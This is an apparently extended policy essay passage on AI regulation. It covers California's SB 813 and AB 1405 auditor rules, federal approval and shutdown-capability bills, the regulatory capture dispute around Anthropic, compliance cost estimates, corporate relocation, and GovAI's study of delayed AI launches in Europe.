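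SB 813 addresses the lack of verification and gives developers a legal reason to seek it. But it could lead them to shop for a lenient verifier. If one verifier finds serious faults in 30% of the models it examines and another in 3%, and both reports count equally in court, most developers will hire the second. Malta's crypto licenses and Europe's certifiers for high-risk AI create the same incentive. The state can limit this by withdrawing certification from careless verifiers, if somebody checks their work.

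The second law, AB 1405, deals more directly with auditors' independence. From 2029, it requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to join a state registry and meet standards on independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. AB 1405 could shrink the already small pool of evaluators, because some of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that make them. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls.

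The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies would then have auditors a year before Illinois requires them and two years before California's registry opens. But the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before it's settled what the auditors should check. Because the commitment is voluntary, the government also has few options if a company hires a weak auditor or withdraws.

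Some proposals would make independent checks compulsory. A second version of New York's act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might let the state limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). California's November review also recommends mandatory testing. Companies would also have to develop an independently verified plan for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California. Mandatory audits would cover developers that would never volunteer for one. But they would also suddenly increase demand for auditors, and a company that needs an auditor's signature by a legal deadline may accept a superficial audit.

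### Approval, and the bills in Congress

The proposed federal MONITOR Act would go further than auditing and set up an approval regime. Approval addresses the main weakness of filing, which is that a poor document rarely stops anything. An AI developer that needed approval before release would have to answer officials' questions first.

Requiring approval before release would cause delay, which matters more for AI than for most products. New York took almost three years to approve its first five BitLicense holders. A three-month review would use up much of the time in which a new model leads the market, and as with other licenses, the wait would hurt startups most. Approval before release would also come too late for an accident during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, unless it also covered testing and internal use.

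A narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, quoted by Spangler, would require developers to have the "technical ability" to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. That is easier to test than a general promise of safety, because an inspector can ask for a demonstration. It wouldn't help with a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, and a developer would have to notice a problem before it could intervene.

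Federal law could also weaken the state schemes. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a first step toward transparency but considers it inadequate as a national standard. If Congress adopted a law like SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audit requirement, possibly before the first audit in 2028.

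## Market entry and relocation under AI rules

SB 53 and the laws modeled on it exempt small developers from most requirements. Critics often say these laws protect large developers from competition, but there is little evidence of that so far. Critics also warn that AI rules will drive companies and products elsewhere. Some products have reached Europe late or not at all, but mostly because of the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

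### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. On this theory, a law that requires lawyers and safety researchers adds less to a leading laboratory's costs than to a newcomer's, because the laboratory already employs them, so it would gain by frightening legislators into passing one.

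A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The exemption covers most of the law's duties, but not all of them. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This last argument is a good answer for startups that build on Claude, but not for those that train competing models.

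SB 53's history also fits the capture theory poorly. A California State Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to satisfy opponents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly. If the bill had promised large developers an obvious advantage, more of them would probably have supported it. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also criticized a draft of that act for "overly broad/unclear" definitions, and it connects his remark to worries about smaller developers.

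OpenAI has since also come to favor stricter rules, and suspicion of the companies' motives has grown. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who treat the companies' fears as sincere, then suggests that the companies may want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it is more useful to ask who would bear the burden of each proposal. SB 53 places most of its burden on the largest companies, including Anthropic. Amodei's September 2026 request for an antitrust waiver is harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he asked Washington for the waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse.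 Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the leaders slowed down together, smaller firms might catch up. But antitrust law restricts such talks because competitors can also use them to divide a market, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two uses apart.

### What compliance costs

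The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It used a draft of the AI Act that was stricter on these models than the other versions then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that testing would take five extra people three months, at San Francisco salaries. It added an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, and it assumed longer tests for larger models.

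| Training compute | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model requires 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70% higher. Compliance therefore costs the smaller developer a share of its investment 19 times as large, which is how such rules entrench larger companies. But a company that can invest €61 million in a model is unlikely to give up over another €0.8 million.

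The Future Society used these figures to argue for stricter rules. It counted the full price of buying the chips, which makes compliance's share of the cost look small because a developer can reuse the chips for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone, and compliance would still cost less than 3% of that.

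Compliance could take a much larger share of training costs for an efficient developer. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. The Future Society's method would give a compliance cost of roughly €0.9 million for a model that size, or about a sixth of the cost of the run. DeepSeek-V3 is below the thresholds in the EU and American laws, so its developer doesn't face these costs. But a lower compute threshold could impose them on similar developers, which is a good reason to combine it with a revenue test.

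Estimates for the American laws are rougher. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with a draft of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. The draft also required outside audits, which the final act doesn't. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable", and using language models hardly makes them more reliable.

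Critics often cite a much larger number. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) says that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to development costs, and that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 publication by Laurer and colleagues. The 17% was for high-risk uses, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the figure is of little use for estimating the cost of releasing one. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) nevertheless gives 17% as the general overhead on AI systems.

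Small companies have a stronger complaint about laws on the uses of AI, because these laws often have no compute threshold to protect them. The Fortune essay describes a hiring tool that has to meet separate requirements in California, Colorado and New York City. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized company that spent heavily on staff and consultants "without any of this generating real value for the product". KIBV lobbies for lighter rules, so it is likely to pick such examples, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also notes that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so.

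### Who could still lose

A company just below $500 million in revenue has a reason to stay there, but not a strong one. Suppose its revenue would grow from $480 million to $520 million, and the extra duties, including the Illinois audit, would cost $3 million a year. If it stayed at $480 million, it would give up $40 million in sales to save $3 million. The chemical company with 99 tonnes of sales had a much stronger reason to stay below its threshold.

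Open-weight developers are more exposed to AI rules. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, repair its safeguards or switch it off. Such a developer can publish a safety framework as easily as any other, but a duty to monitor use or keep the ability to shut a model down could be impossible to meet. The charge of regulatory capture is also more plausible here, because companies that sell access to closed models compete with free ones. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, describes an open letter that Nvidia organized in July against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, didn't sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick replies that the restrictions it favors would remove what makes open-weight models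 useful.

Companies that modify a covered model face less risk, because the EU's one-third rule and California's definition exclude most of them. A European company that exceeded the one-third threshold might have to assess a model without having seen its original training, and would depend on the original developer for much of the information.

Licensing would add a wait for approval, which would cost newcomers most. Suppose a startup spends $20 million a month on staff and chips and has nothing to sell until it releases its first model. A three-month wait would cost it $60 million, more than 30 times The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out how approval before development and release could work, notes that the cost of training frontier models already shuts out most firms. The wait would therefore mainly threaten the few well-funded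 newcomers that can still challenge the leaders.

Nobody can yet tell whether the state laws have reduced entry. SB 53 has applied for only 11 months, and so few companies train models near 10^26 operations that a single entry or exit would noticeably change the total. The cost of chips could also mask any effect of the law. Business customers' choice of suppliers is worth watching, because websites dropped small vendors more readily than Google when the GDPR began to apply. A bank might similarly prefer an AI supplier with an audited safety framework, even though the law doesn't require small suppliers to have one.

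### Where a rule applies

A company can respond to an AI law by moving its headquarters, training its models in a data center abroad, or keeping a product out of the market. Its customers can also turn to a foreign open-weight model. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the law applies where a developer offers a model or where it trains one.

The EU's duties apply once a developer first makes a model available in the EU, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Suppose a Paris company earns €30 million a year from European customers and spends €1 million on compliance. Moving to Zurich would save nothing as long as it kept those customers. If the duties applied only to models trained in France, the company could train in a rented Canadian data center, save the €1 million and keep selling in Paris.

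New York's RAISE Act applies both to developing AI models in the state and to serving customers there, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company that moved its engineers to New Jersey would therefore still be covered unless it also gave up its New York customers, as some crypto firms did in 2015. Giving up those customers would cost a developer of general-purpose models far more than it cost a small crypto exchange.

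A state AI law that reaches companies outside the state is open to constitutional challenge. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and that the Constitution doesn't allow this when the costs far outweigh the local benefits. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A state could avoid this objection by covering only companies with offices in the state, but the law would then be much easier to escape.

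Limits on AI training would create a strong reason to relocate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a possible ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. A country that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its rivals, so the ban would depend on international monitoring of large data centers. Even then, researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Enforcement would be easier than policing bitcoin mining after China's ban, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers and training a frontier model may require 10,000 or more chips. But the finished model can run on a few chips, so preventing a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterward.

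Little evidence so far supports predictions that the disclosure laws would drive companies away. In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Governor Newsom not to approve rules that might push startups out of California, according to *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53*. There seems to be no documented case of a company leaving California because of SB 53, or New York because of the RAISE Act, which doesn't apply until January 2027. If a company does leave, its stated reason will need checking, because differences in taxes, housing and electricity prices between states could also explain the move.

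### Late launches in Europe

Rules that cover any product offered in a market give companies a reason to withhold products from that market, and some have done so in Europe. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research institute GovAI of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the most, at about 26% of its releases in the EU.

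GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets mainly to regulation, and most of those to data protection law. Developers were often unsure whether they could train models on Europeans' personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, when the Commission could not yet enforce them.

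Britain inherited the GDPR, so its lower rate of delays suggests that the text of the law is only partly responsible for them. GovAI points to tougher enforcement in the EU and to regulators that took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. If that is right, regulators could prevent some delays by answering developers' questions sooner, without weakening anyone's rights.

GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, including the companies' own explanations. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of slowing launches to make a political point. The timing of releases gives some reason to doubt this for the four companies in the study. They released every public model in the EU on time from January to May 2026, when the EU was negotiating changes to the AI Act and a protest would have been most useful.

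The stated causes of delays vary from case to case. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after the Irish Data Protection Commission raised concerns, according to CEPA. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Meta put off upgrades to its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 and blamed the GDPR. When a new ChatGPT feature was delayed in the EU that year, the press attributed the delay to the AI Act's ban on software that infers people's emotions. But Taylor Wessing notes that this ban covers only workplaces and schools, and OpenAI released the feature across the EU in October.

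Apple, which GovAI didn't study, blames a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple cited the DMA when it delayed its AI features in 2024, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). It cited the law again in June 2026, when it said it couldn't launch its redesigned Siri on iPhones in the EU. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the Commission rejected all its proposed solutions. Apple has a commercial interest in keeping its system closed, so its account isn't neutral.

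These delays often do only modest harm. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus when it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers who built products on it had access on the same day as Americans. Some delays also benefited people. A regulator that makes a company wait until it has a lawful basis for using people's messages is applying the law as intended. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that GovAI researcher John Lidiard wants policymakers to consider late access when they design AI rules.

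Customers who can't get an American product may choose a Chinese one. Masnick notes that the leading Chinese models tend to be open-weight, so a European company can run Kimi or Qwen on its own computers. The AI Act still applies to a foreign developer that offers a model in the EU, but the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from one with no office or revenue there. Nobody has shown how much regulation contributes to the switch to Chinese models. Many customers would choose them anyway because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

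The AI Act could begin to cause delays of its own. In August 2026 the Commission gained enforcement powers that allow it to restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. GovAI's data end before either development. GovAI also suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model.

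### The delay of Europe's high-risk rules

The EU has already relaxed part of the AI Act over fears for its competitiveness. Negotiators agreed on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on May 7, 2026, according to AI Central. The agreement postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, by a year, to August 2028. It did not change the duties for the largest general-purpose models.

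Competitiveness was only one reason Europe delayed some of its AI rules. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* says the delay followed complaints from businesses and policymakers that the law put European companies at a disadvantage. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also found that the technical standards for high-risk systems didn't exist yet, and that countries were late in naming authorities and certifiers. Without the standards, a small company would have had to pay consultants to guess what the law required. According to Pinsent Masons, the Omnibus also reduces paperwork for smaller firms, partly to avoid concentrating the market.

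Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because companies will face nearly the same duties later. Others fear that the EU is giving up protection. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that one of the most controversial changes ends companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. Uuk describes civil society groups urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

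Some delay was sensible because the standards were missing, but companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors could keep, and a second postponement would encourage companies to wait. The delay also does little about late launches, because it changed rules that hadn't yet applied and that GovAI didn't find to be a cause. The data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which is meant to make AI training easier, addresses late launches more directly and is still before the European Parliament. Evidence of what the high-risk duties cost in practice won't exist until 2028 at the earliest.
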